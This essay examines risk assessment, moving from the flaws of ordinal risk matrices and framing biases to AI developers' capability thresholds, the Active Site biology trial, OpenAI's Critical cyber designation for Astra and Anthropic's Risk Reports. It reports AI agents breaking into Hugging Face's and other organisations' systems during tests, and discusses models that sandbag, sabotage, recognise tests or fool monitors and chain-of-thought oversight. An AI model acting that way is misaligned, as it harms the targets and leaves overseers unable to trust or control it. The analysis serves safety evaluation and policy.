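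*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example that uses an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both spills get the top frequency rating. The first is rated negligible in severity and medium overall, while the second is rated high overall. But the small spills add up to about 52 pounds a week, five times as much as the large one.

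A four-cell grid can show the general problem. Suppose a company calls a yearly probability high if it is above 50 per cent, and a loss high if it is above \$50 million. It rates a hazard high if both are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

| Hazard | Yearly probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | \$5 million | Medium | \$3.5 million |
| B | 40% | \$35 million | Low | \$14 million |
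| C | 5% | \$70 million | Medium | \$3.5 million |

A manager who deals with the medium risks first will leave the largest one until last. In each row, the percentage and the loss in millions add up to 75. If a company's hazards all follow this pattern, the probability is $f$ per cent and the loss is $75 - f$ million dollars, so the expected loss in millions is

$$\frac{f(75 - f)}{100}$$

The expected loss is largest when $f$ is 37.5 and falls towards zero at either end of the range. Hazards with $f$ between 25 and 50 are rated low, although their expected loss is at least \$12.5 million. All other hazards are rated medium, and their expected loss is below \$12.5 million. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between a low and a medium hazard wrong, so a manager would do better by choosing between them at random.

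This happens because the more probable hazards are the less severe ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that this pattern is common because risk management has made the worst accidents rare. They tested a larger matrix on 12 infections that people could catch from donated blood in Canada. The more severe infections were rarer, but every infection the matrix rated medium still had a higher calculated risk than those rated low. They found a reversal only when they added invented infections to fill gaps in the data. They concluded that organisations could keep using matrices as long as the ratings inform decisions rather than settle them.

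The test somewhat favored the matrix because the researchers calculated each risk from the same severity categories they used in the grid, so the two rankings were bound to agree to some extent. Even so, the "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. A larger grid with sensible boundaries makes reversals less common, but it can't show whether a precaution is worth its cost.

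### The attraction of certainty

People also turn degrees into categories on their own. In 2018, after experiments with 1,851 participants, the psychologists Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil described a "binary bias": people summarising a set of results tend to sort them into two groups and compare the groups' sizes, giving too little weight to how strong each result is. Suppose three studies find that a safeguard slightly reduces a danger, and a fourth finds that the safeguard greatly increases it. Someone with this bias would count three results against one and conclude that the safeguard works.

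The wording of a choice can change which option people prefer, even when the numbers are the same. LeClerc describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people how to respond to a disease that will kill 600 people. Given a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, 78 per cent chose the gamble. A company that weighs risks by degree could therefore reach opposite decisions depending on whether its analysts count lives saved or lives lost.

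Kahneman and Tversky also found that people dislike partial protection. In 1979 they asked 95 students to imagine that they were undecided about insuring some property, then offered them "probabilistic insurance". The customer would pay half the premium. If damage occurred, there was a 50 per cent chance that the customer would pay the other half and the insurer would cover the whole loss. Otherwise, the insurer would refund the payment and cover nothing. Under the standard theory of rational choice, a cautious person who is undecided about full insurance should want this policy, but 80 per cent of the students did not.

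Nearly all safety measures are like this policy, because they make a disaster less likely without ruling it out. If people undervalue partial protection, they will also pay too much to remove the last of a risk. In a 1993 study by Jonathan Baron and colleagues, respondents compared clean-up plans for two waste sites, one causing eight cancer cases a year and the other four. Two of the plans would each prevent six cases across both sites. A third would prevent only five, but these would include all four at the smaller site, and 42 per cent of respondents ranked it above at least one of the plans that would prevent six.

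Waldron's account of security gives these respondents a partial defence. People who live near a completely safe site can stop worrying about it and make plans, which has value beyond the cases prevented. But it is hard to see why peace of mind for the neighbours of one site should outweigh an extra case of cancer at the other. The risk of a catastrophe can rarely be eliminated anyway. Cutting the chance of a pandemic from 2 to 1 per cent prevents as many deaths on average as cutting it from 1 per cent to zero, but a public that values only eliminating the risk may refuse to pay for the cut from 2 to 1 per cent.

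### Colours without instructions

From 2002 to 2011, the American government used a five-colour scale to tell the public how great the danger of terrorism was, from green for low to red for severe. Friedman and colleagues cite the scale as an example of vague communication. Officials attached no probabilities to the colours, so nobody could tell how much more dangerous an orange day was than a yellow one.

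The colours also did not tell most people what to do. A family that heard the level had risen from yellow to orange learned only that it should be more watchful, not where or for what. The national level never fell below yellow in nine years, so the two lowest colours went unused. Officials had little reason to use them, because they would have taken the blame if an attack had followed.

The scale therefore had the advantages of neither framing. With a probability, people could have weighed a precaution against its cost, and with a threshold tied to an action, they would have known when to take it. The bulletins that replaced the colours in 2011 were meant to describe a particular threat, recommend steps and carry an end date.

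### Estimating a risk and telling people about it

In 1961, President Kennedy asked his military chiefs to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. As Friedman and colleagues recount, the chiefs privately put the chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro at about 30 per cent, but their written report said that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy, who was given this category instead of the numerical estimate, thought the odds were good.

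The evidence for using probabilities instead of categories is strong where forecasters can learn from results. Rounding probabilities into categories discards information, and risk matrices can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Analysts can also convert a probability into a category later, but not the reverse. The case is weaker for catastrophes, because forecasters never find out whether 1 in 1,000 was a better estimate than 1 in 100.

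In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 per cent. With eight billion people alive, these figures imply about 240 million and 30 million expected deaths. An analyst who replaced both numbers with "remote" would hide the disagreement and the enormous expected loss that even the lower estimate implies.

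Whether to communicate risk in degrees depends on the audience. Kennedy had advisers who could have helped him weigh the 30 per cent figure against the consequences of failure. The students who read that there was a 31 per cent chance of extreme cold had no advisers, and most of them took the number as a reason not to act. Experience may make people even less likely to act on a small risk. LeClerc cites research in which people gave small probabilities less weight after many trials in which nothing happened. A company that has released ten models without a disaster may likewise come to treat a 1 per cent risk as zero.

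Another reason for weather forecasters to publish probabilities is that people have different amounts at stake. If there is a 20 per cent chance of frost, a fruit grower may need to act while a neighbour with no crops can ignore it. Each can apply a different cut-off to the same number. When a company releases an AI model, it makes one decision for everyone, and people who would have chosen a stricter cut-off can't opt out. They can still use a published probability to judge whether the company decided well.

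The most promising message for the public in these experiments combines a recommendation with the probability behind it. That combination reduced costs on ordinary nights, even after many false alarms. LeClerc did not test it on the night of extreme cold, the scenario in these experiments closest to a catastrophe.

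## Capability thresholds in decisions to release AI models

AI developers mostly use categories rather than probabilities to decide whether to release a model. A company identifies a harm and the ability a model would need to cause it or help someone cause it, tests for that ability, and requires extra safeguards if the model has it. Anthropic adopted such a policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announces a new policy and reviews how well the old one worked.

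### From a harm to a safeguard

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the five criteria OpenAI uses to choose which dangers to prepare for: a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself meet all five. Models that deliberately do badly in tests or undermine their own safeguards do not yet meet all five, so OpenAI is studying those dangers without setting thresholds for them. It makes sense to require that a risk be measurable, because a threshold is useless without a test, but this requirement leaves some of the dangers that are hardest to detect without a threshold, however severe they might be.

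For each danger that qualifies, OpenAI defines two levels. A *High* model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a *Critical* model could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

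Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model could help people make dangerous weapons, for example, Anthropic had to move from ASL-2 to the stricter ASL-3, which required better defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The company described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it expected to understand more powerful models better as it got closer to building them.

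Under either policy, a company can still release a model that has crossed a threshold if its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it doesn't define this with a number. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company therefore applies a threshold to the model's abilities and then makes a judgment of degree about the remaining risk.

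### Deriving the line from a level of risk

A capability threshold doesn't show how much risk a company accepts. A company could easily set a cyber threshold that allows ten times as much risk as its biological one and never notice. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose that a company first decide what probability of a given harm is acceptable. It then maps how a model's abilities could lead to that harm. Finally, it works out which level of ability would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. The company uses the resulting capability threshold in daily decisions because abilities are much easier to test than risks.

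Suppose a company decides that a release may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack. Suppose also that each would-be attacker currently has a 0.01 per cent chance of success. How much the model may help them then depends on how many people try.

| Would-be attackers per year | Largest acceptable rise in each one's chance | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
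| 5 | 0.02 points | Model triples the chance of success |
| 20 | 0.005 points | Model multiplies it by 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.001 points | Model multiplies it by 1.1 |

If safeguards keep nine out of ten attackers from using the model, the threshold for 20 attackers rises from 1.5 to 6. A capability threshold should therefore rise as safeguards improve, but it also depends heavily on a number that nobody knows. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions rather than determine them until the estimates become more reliable.

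Companies have adopted only part of this proposal. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define those thresholds by capabilities instead of probabilities. Koessler and colleagues found at the time that companies had begun to model routes to harm, but mostly asked whether a harm was possible rather than how likely it was. OpenAI's 2025 levels still describe capabilities without attaching probabilities to them. Anthropic came somewhat closer. Karnofsky, who led the work on its new policy, says the company had chosen its safeguards by asking in the abstract what would keep risk low. But Anthropic didn't publish a figure for "low" that would let anyone check the thresholds.

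### What the thresholds achieved

Anthropic says its old policy led it to develop stronger safeguards, especially filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found it could run them at reasonable cost.

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very like the policy. Good filters need work from many departments. Engineers have to build them into every product and keep them cheap to run, while other staff deal with customers whose harmless questions are blocked, decide who deserves an exemption, and make sure partners who sell the model use the same filters. Without a shared requirement, only some of these people would have treated the job as urgent, and the defences would have had gaps. But he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

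The effect on Anthropic's protection against theft was more mixed. Karnofsky says the ASL-3 standard led the company to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data can leave its network, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal. He worries that it left out many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Managers who must meet a standard have a reason to spend on what it requires, even if the same money would reduce more risk elsewhere.

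All this evidence comes from Anthropic and one of its employees, and nobody can observe what the company would have done without the policy. The account of the filters is still fairly convincing because it explains how the threshold changed people's work. The claim that the policy influenced other companies is weaker, because those that also introduced filters for biological weapons faced the same danger and might have done so anyway.

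### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had expected tests to show when a model crossed a threshold, but it found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models know enough biology to pass most quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. It can't show that the risk is high either, because a model that passes these tests may still be of little use to a terrorist in a laboratory.

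Suppose a company sets a threshold at 50 on a scale of ability, and its tests can be wrong by up to 15 points in either direction. A model that scores between 35 and 65 could be on either side of the threshold. If each new model scores 10 points higher than the last, the company will develop about three in a row without knowing whether those models have crossed it. A more accurate test would narrow that range, but only if the company could finish it before the next model arrived.

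When Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold, it acted as if the model had. That was a sensible rule for its own safeguards, which it had the resources to implement, but it was much less useful for persuading anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would prompt governments and other companies to act, but a developer that says only that it can't prove its model safe gives them a weak reason to do so.

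### A trial with 153 novices

The Active Site trial tested the disputed ability more directly than a quiz could. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave novices 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use both the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use. Three core tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that can't replicate on its own.

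| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main result, in the last row, is based on only nine successes. If two more people with AI had succeeded, their success rate would have been 7.8 per cent, higher than the rate for people without AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

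Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by about 1.3, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. In the earlier example, a company that expected five attackers a year could conclude that these models were below its threshold of 3. A company that expected 20 could not tell, because its threshold of 1.5 lies inside the range.

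Real attackers would find the work harder than the participants did, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. But many participants used the AI poorly, so attackers who used it well might get more help from it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Anthropic notes that more powerful models are available by the time a study like this is finished.

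By contrast, in a study of biosecurity tasks done on computers, Scale Labs, working with SecureBio and university researchers, found that novices with AI consistently outperformed novices who had only internet search, and outperformed trained experts on several tests. Both studies can be right, since the computer tasks required no hands-on laboratory skill. But companies that relied on different studies could place their models on opposite sides of the threshold.

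Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that many experts had expected a larger effect, and that the trial's data give some confidence that there wasn't one. People with AI also got further through nearly every procedure, even when they didn't finish. This evidence helps a company that decides by degree, but it does little for a company that has to rule out serious help to novices.

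### Pressure on the people who assess

When tests are uncertain, developers have to use judgment, and the consequences of a verdict can influence that judgment. Anthropic was able to assume the worst at ASL-3, but doing so at the next levels would have been extremely disruptive. Staff generally understood that they would then have to protect the model's weights against state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing or nearly pausing development, potentially for years.

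Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, or that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. Declaring the opposite could have badly damaged the company and, in his view, would have done the public little good. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. He wanted to replace the policy, so he had a reason to stress its faults, but he also saw the assessments up close, and the admission is unflattering to his employer.

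Even honest assessors might give in to such pressure without noticing. Suppose there are five defensible ways to interpret a set of tests, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of putting the model below the threshold. The chance that at least one does is 97 per cent. A company that looks for a reassuring interpretation will nearly always find one. (A company under a threshold may also do better by not testing at all, as with release A.)

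Koessler and colleagues foresee a similar problem with risk thresholds and suggest some remedies. Regulators could check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. Companies could also divide the question among several assessors. One might estimate how much a model helps people plan a biological attack, another how much it helps them acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it. Each assessor would then have less idea which answer would allow the model's release. The same precautions would work for capability thresholds, though they would not make the consequences of an unwelcome answer any less severe.

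### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had come to this conclusion only the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning for dangerous actions whenever Astra acted as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release.

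By 1 September, OpenAI had designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the answers had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in a component of web browsers. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer, and it took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

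OpenAI resolved its uncertainty about cybersecurity in 25 days, whereas Anthropic still had no clear answer about biology more than nine months after it activated its safeguards. Cybersecurity is easier to test because an attack on a computer either works or fails, and testers can find out within hours without endangering anyone. OpenAI still had to use some judgment, because its definition requires success against "many" well-defended systems and the expert tests it describes covered one browser and one operating system. But it used the definition it had published in 2025 and didn't change it to keep Astra below the threshold.

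The designation did not prevent a release. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities, and defenders would get wider access later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company admitted that these limits would block some legitimate defensive work. The limits also had a commercial downside, since Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI saw sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

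It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI did because of the threshold. In July, agents based on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI says it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after that incident to secure its training systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the incident and Astra's possible Critical level as evidence of growing risk. The company would probably have tightened its security after such an embarrassing failure even without a framework.

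The threshold had a clearer effect on the announcement of 7 August, and it seems to have led to earlier disclosure, some delay and perhaps tighter access. OpenAI published an unwelcome finding about an unreleased model within a day, and it directly linked the new security rules and the pause in some of its work on Astra to that finding. It may also have restricted the cyber tools because of the designation, although it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each release since February.

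The framework did not determine how safe Astra had to be before release. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true risk should be much lower, because attackers also face separate filters and OpenAI watches suspicious accounts. But the framework contains no figure that would have required the company to wait if the refusal rate had been 85 per cent.

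Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so more capable models have no further threshold to cross. In October, the company released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold, to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users who use its agent tools. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) says that Terra keeps the protections built for Astra, and gives typing invoices into accounting software as an example of its use. A month later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Once several models have reached the top level, the company has to distinguish between them by how they behave and how well its safeguards work.

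OpenAI was already changing its rules before it released Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began to rewrite the framework in August, and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. OpenAI had good reason to learn from the breach, but it is also free to loosen a rule that becomes inconvenient.

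### Who chooses the line

Lawmakers have begun to require thresholds but have mostly let developers choose them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large AI developers publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law sets the size of the harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over \$1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous or what probability of harm is too high.

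Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each major risk, signatories must define measurable tiers based at least partly on what a model can do, and explain how they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Probability estimates are optional. Developers make these choices first, and the EU's AI Office can then question them.

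The AI Act applies its strictest rules to models that pose a systemic risk, and it presumes that a model does so if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train it. Koessler and colleagues consider such a threshold useful only for selecting models that deserve a closer look, because the amount of computing is a poor indicator of the harm a model could do. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, as British nuclear regulators already do.

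OpenAI has since proposed that companies share a set of capability thresholds and prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company would base the thresholds on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. Perplexity is precise, but it has much the same weakness as the amount of computing, because a model that predicts text better is not necessarily better at making weapons. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. A government that chose the threshold would still need its own way to measure models,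 or it would have to rely on developers to report whether their models had crossed it.

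## Graded assessments in decisions to release AI models

In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports, in which it says how high it thinks a risk is rather than whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has started to work towards safety cases, in which it would argue that a model is safe enough to continue training or move to the next stage. Companies that work this way have to judge much more than a model's abilities, and outsiders have to decide how much to believe them.

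### What a Risk Report does

Anthropic first tried the format on the models it offered in summer 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not quite negligible risk that those models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

The first full version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), covers four dangers: models that sabotage the organisations using them, automated research that speeds up technology too much, known chemical and biological weapons, and new chemical and biological weapons. For each, Anthropic explains how the harm could occur, what its models can do and which safeguards it has, then states a level of risk. It plans to publish a report every three to six months and includes models that only its own staff use.

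In the sabotage section, the level of risk depends on more than a model's capabilities. Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people check what they produce, but highly plausible if models routinely do such work with as little oversight as senior engineers. Between those cases, the risk depends on how often models have dangerous goals and how well the company monitors them. Anthropic also measures the size of a harm by its expected loss, so sabotage that made a global catastrophe 50 per cent more likely would count as about half as harmful as the catastrophe itself.

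In February, Anthropic rated the risk from new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the other three as very low.

### One argument in the August report

The longest chain of reasoning in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August concerns misaligned models. Anthropic separates misalignment it already knows about from misalignment it doesn't. It divides the unknown kind into *pervasive* misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour across so many situations that tests should reveal it, and *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The total risk is the sum of these three cases:

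$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k\,h_k\,u_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the misalignment exists, $h_k$ is the expected harm if it does, and $u_k$ is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter under the name thezvi, examines the reasoning claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can use it. Anthropic's claims contain words such as "unlikely" where the formula needs numbers.

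Anthropic gives four reasons for the claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Experience with earlier models and alignment tests on the current ones each support "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to produce bad behaviour, and a review of how the company trained the current models, each support "somewhat unlikely". No single reason is enough for "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them.

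If someone starts with even odds, and each "unlikely" divides the odds of hidden misalignment by five while each "somewhat unlikely" divides them by two, the four reasons together divide the odds by 100, leaving a probability of about 1 per cent. This calculation assumes that the reasons are independent. If models can recognise when people are testing them, both the record of earlier models and the latest tests could be misleading in the same way. If those two count as one reason, the odds are divided by only 20, and the probability is about 5 per cent. Anthropic lists this problem as a limitation, but Mowshowitz thinks the company underrates it, because a dangerously misaligned model would have the most reason to behave well in tests.

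The same dependence affects $u$. If safeguards normally prevent 90 per cent of the harm, a 1 per cent chance of pervasive misalignment contributes 0.1 per cent of $h$ to the total. But a model that had fooled every test would probably be good at fooling monitors too, and if safeguards prevented only 30 per cent of the harm it could do, the contribution would be 0.7 per cent of $h$. Anthropic partly allows for this by calling mitigation only "somewhat likely" here, but "likely" in the other two cases. Mowshowitz rejects even "somewhat likely".

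Much of the argument depends on an earlier claim that the models are bad at acting covertly. Anthropic finds that they reason poorly without writing their reasoning down and struggle to leave incriminating details out of it, so monitors can learn a lot by reading it. However, Anthropic discovered that it had sometimes accidentally graded the written reasoning during training, which can teach a model to write what graders like. It estimates that this happened in 5.1 per cent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5. It believes the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful to monitors.

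### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August. Anthropic lists misalignment as its first threat model, which covers catastrophic harms, but SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the rise to a second threat model covering smaller hazards.

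The two ratings don't measure quite the same thing. In February the category was sabotage, which included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had excluded them. The rating rose even though the category had become narrower in this respect.

Anthropic says its arguments probably still support "very low", but it chose "low" because recent incidents, in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, had made it less certain. As with release B, doubt about an estimate can by itself raise the expected loss, so the higher rating need not reflect extra caution. If a company was sure the yearly risk was 1 in 10,000 but now sees a one-in-ten chance that it is 1 in 100, its average estimate rises to about 1 in 900.

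Mowshowitz also finds a simpler reason for the higher rating. Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts.

A second change followed the discovery that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not covered some of the traffic from contractors who rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and involved about 50,000 people. Anthropic then corrected its February rating for this danger from "very low" to "low". The discovery did not change what the models could do in February, so an assessment based on a capability threshold would have stayed the same.

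Neither new rating had a fixed consequence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly and did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. The higher rating may not be the reason, since Anthropic may have built Model 2 for internal work or wanted to avoid helping rivals. Before its staff used Model 2 widely, the company held a formal review and tried the model in settings with better controls. There is no evidence that it would have skipped these steps if the rating had stayed at "very low".

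### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

For each danger, Anthropic reports a marginal risk, with other developers' systems as the baseline, and an absolute risk. It defines absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's, which can differ greatly from the actual total risk. Suppose one developer has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of its four rivals has a 0.5 per cent chance. The first developer's marginal risk is about 0.1 per cent and its absolute risk is about 0.5 per cent, while the actual total risk is about 2.1 per cent.

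Small marginal risks add up, and they add up faster when each is a percentage of the previous total. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent and five companies in turn each release a model that raises the existing risk by 10 per cent, the yearly risk reaches about 1.6 per cent.

| Release | Yearly risk | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
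| Second | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 1.33% | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 1.46% | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |

Each company can truthfully say that it added only a tenth to the existing risk, but after a second round of releases, total risk would be 159 per cent above its starting level.

People disagree about whether a model's risk should be measured against that of rivals' models. Anthropic argues that some precautions make sense only if other companies adopt them too, because a careful company that slowed down alone would let less careful ones take the lead. On this view, a company should ask what difference its own decision makes, and holding back a model protects hardly anyone if attackers can already get the same help from a rival's.

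In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real. They also describe how the exception grew. Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to do so if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund warn that a company relying on such a clause has an incentive to argue that it adds little risk even when it adds a lot.

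A company's own actions also contribute to its rivals' models. Anthropic acknowledges that other developers copy its models' outputs, use Claude in their own work, learn from its research and attract investment because of its success. Suppose rivals create a risk of 1 per cent, but would have created only 0.7 per cent if a leading company had never released its earlier models. If that company's next release raises the total to 1.1 per cent, it can report a marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points, although its releases together have added 0.4.

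The rival baseline is the better guide to a single decision, as long as the company accounts for how its decision affects what rivals do next. Tracking whether the world is becoming more dangerous requires a fixed baseline. A company can publish both figures. If Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk (the comparison with rivals), its policy requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, to approve the Risk Report.

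### Putting numbers on the levels

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic does not strictly define "very low", "low" or "medium". Numerical tiers would make its ratings easier to check. If "very low" meant a yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 100,000 and "low" meant anything from there to 1 in 1,000, the change in August could represent a tiny increase across the boundary or a rise of more than a hundredfold. But outsiders could at least ask for the estimate behind it. A regulator could also specify how benefits count in each tier, as HSE does for factories. Benefits could then justify a release in the middle tier but not in the highest.

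Anthropic does give numbers for one danger, a new kind of biological weapon. As Mowshowitz reports them, it estimates a 1 to 10 per cent chance that any one capable group or state would try to make such a weapon. It gives an attempt a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5 to 20 per cent chance of being used, deliberately or accidentally, in a decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one such actor. For ten, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the range Mowshowitz quotes.

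The two ends of the range differ by a factor of 400. Anthropic notes that a 1 per cent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thinks a new weapon could do at least ten times as much harm as that pandemic. If the expected damage from the COVID-scale event is \$200 billion a year, the expected damage from new weapons is between \$1 billion and \$400 billion a year. An AI developer is responsible only for the damage its models add, but a model that doubled the chance that attempts succeed would double the expected damage.

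Every input to that calculation is a judgement. Mowshowitz thinks some are far too low, especially the chance of accidental use. He also suspects that large countries would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed, in which case analysts shouldn't estimate the first two probabilities separately.

A *Bayesian network* shows such links in a diagram of events, where the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. A simple one for cyberattacks might have two causes: the attacker has working attack code, and the target's defences are weak.

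| Attacker has working code | Defences | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Weak | 50% |
| Yes | Strong | 10% |
| No | Weak | 10% |
| No | Strong | 1% |

Suppose a model writes working code in 60 per cent of tests, attackers without the model do so 10 per cent of the time, and experts judge that 30 per cent of targets have weak defences. Attacks then succeed 14.7 per cent of the time with the model and 5.5 per cent without it, so the model raises the success rate by about 9 percentage points.

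Only the 60 per cent figure comes from measuring the model, and it applies only to the tests. If the model's code works half as often against real targets, the model adds less than 4 points. If the code works as well as in the tests but attackers pick only targets with weak defences, the model adds 20 points. More testing of the model would narrow that range only slightly. But an itemised estimate, unlike the word "low", lets critics see exactly which entry they dispute and lets analysts change it without redoing the rest.

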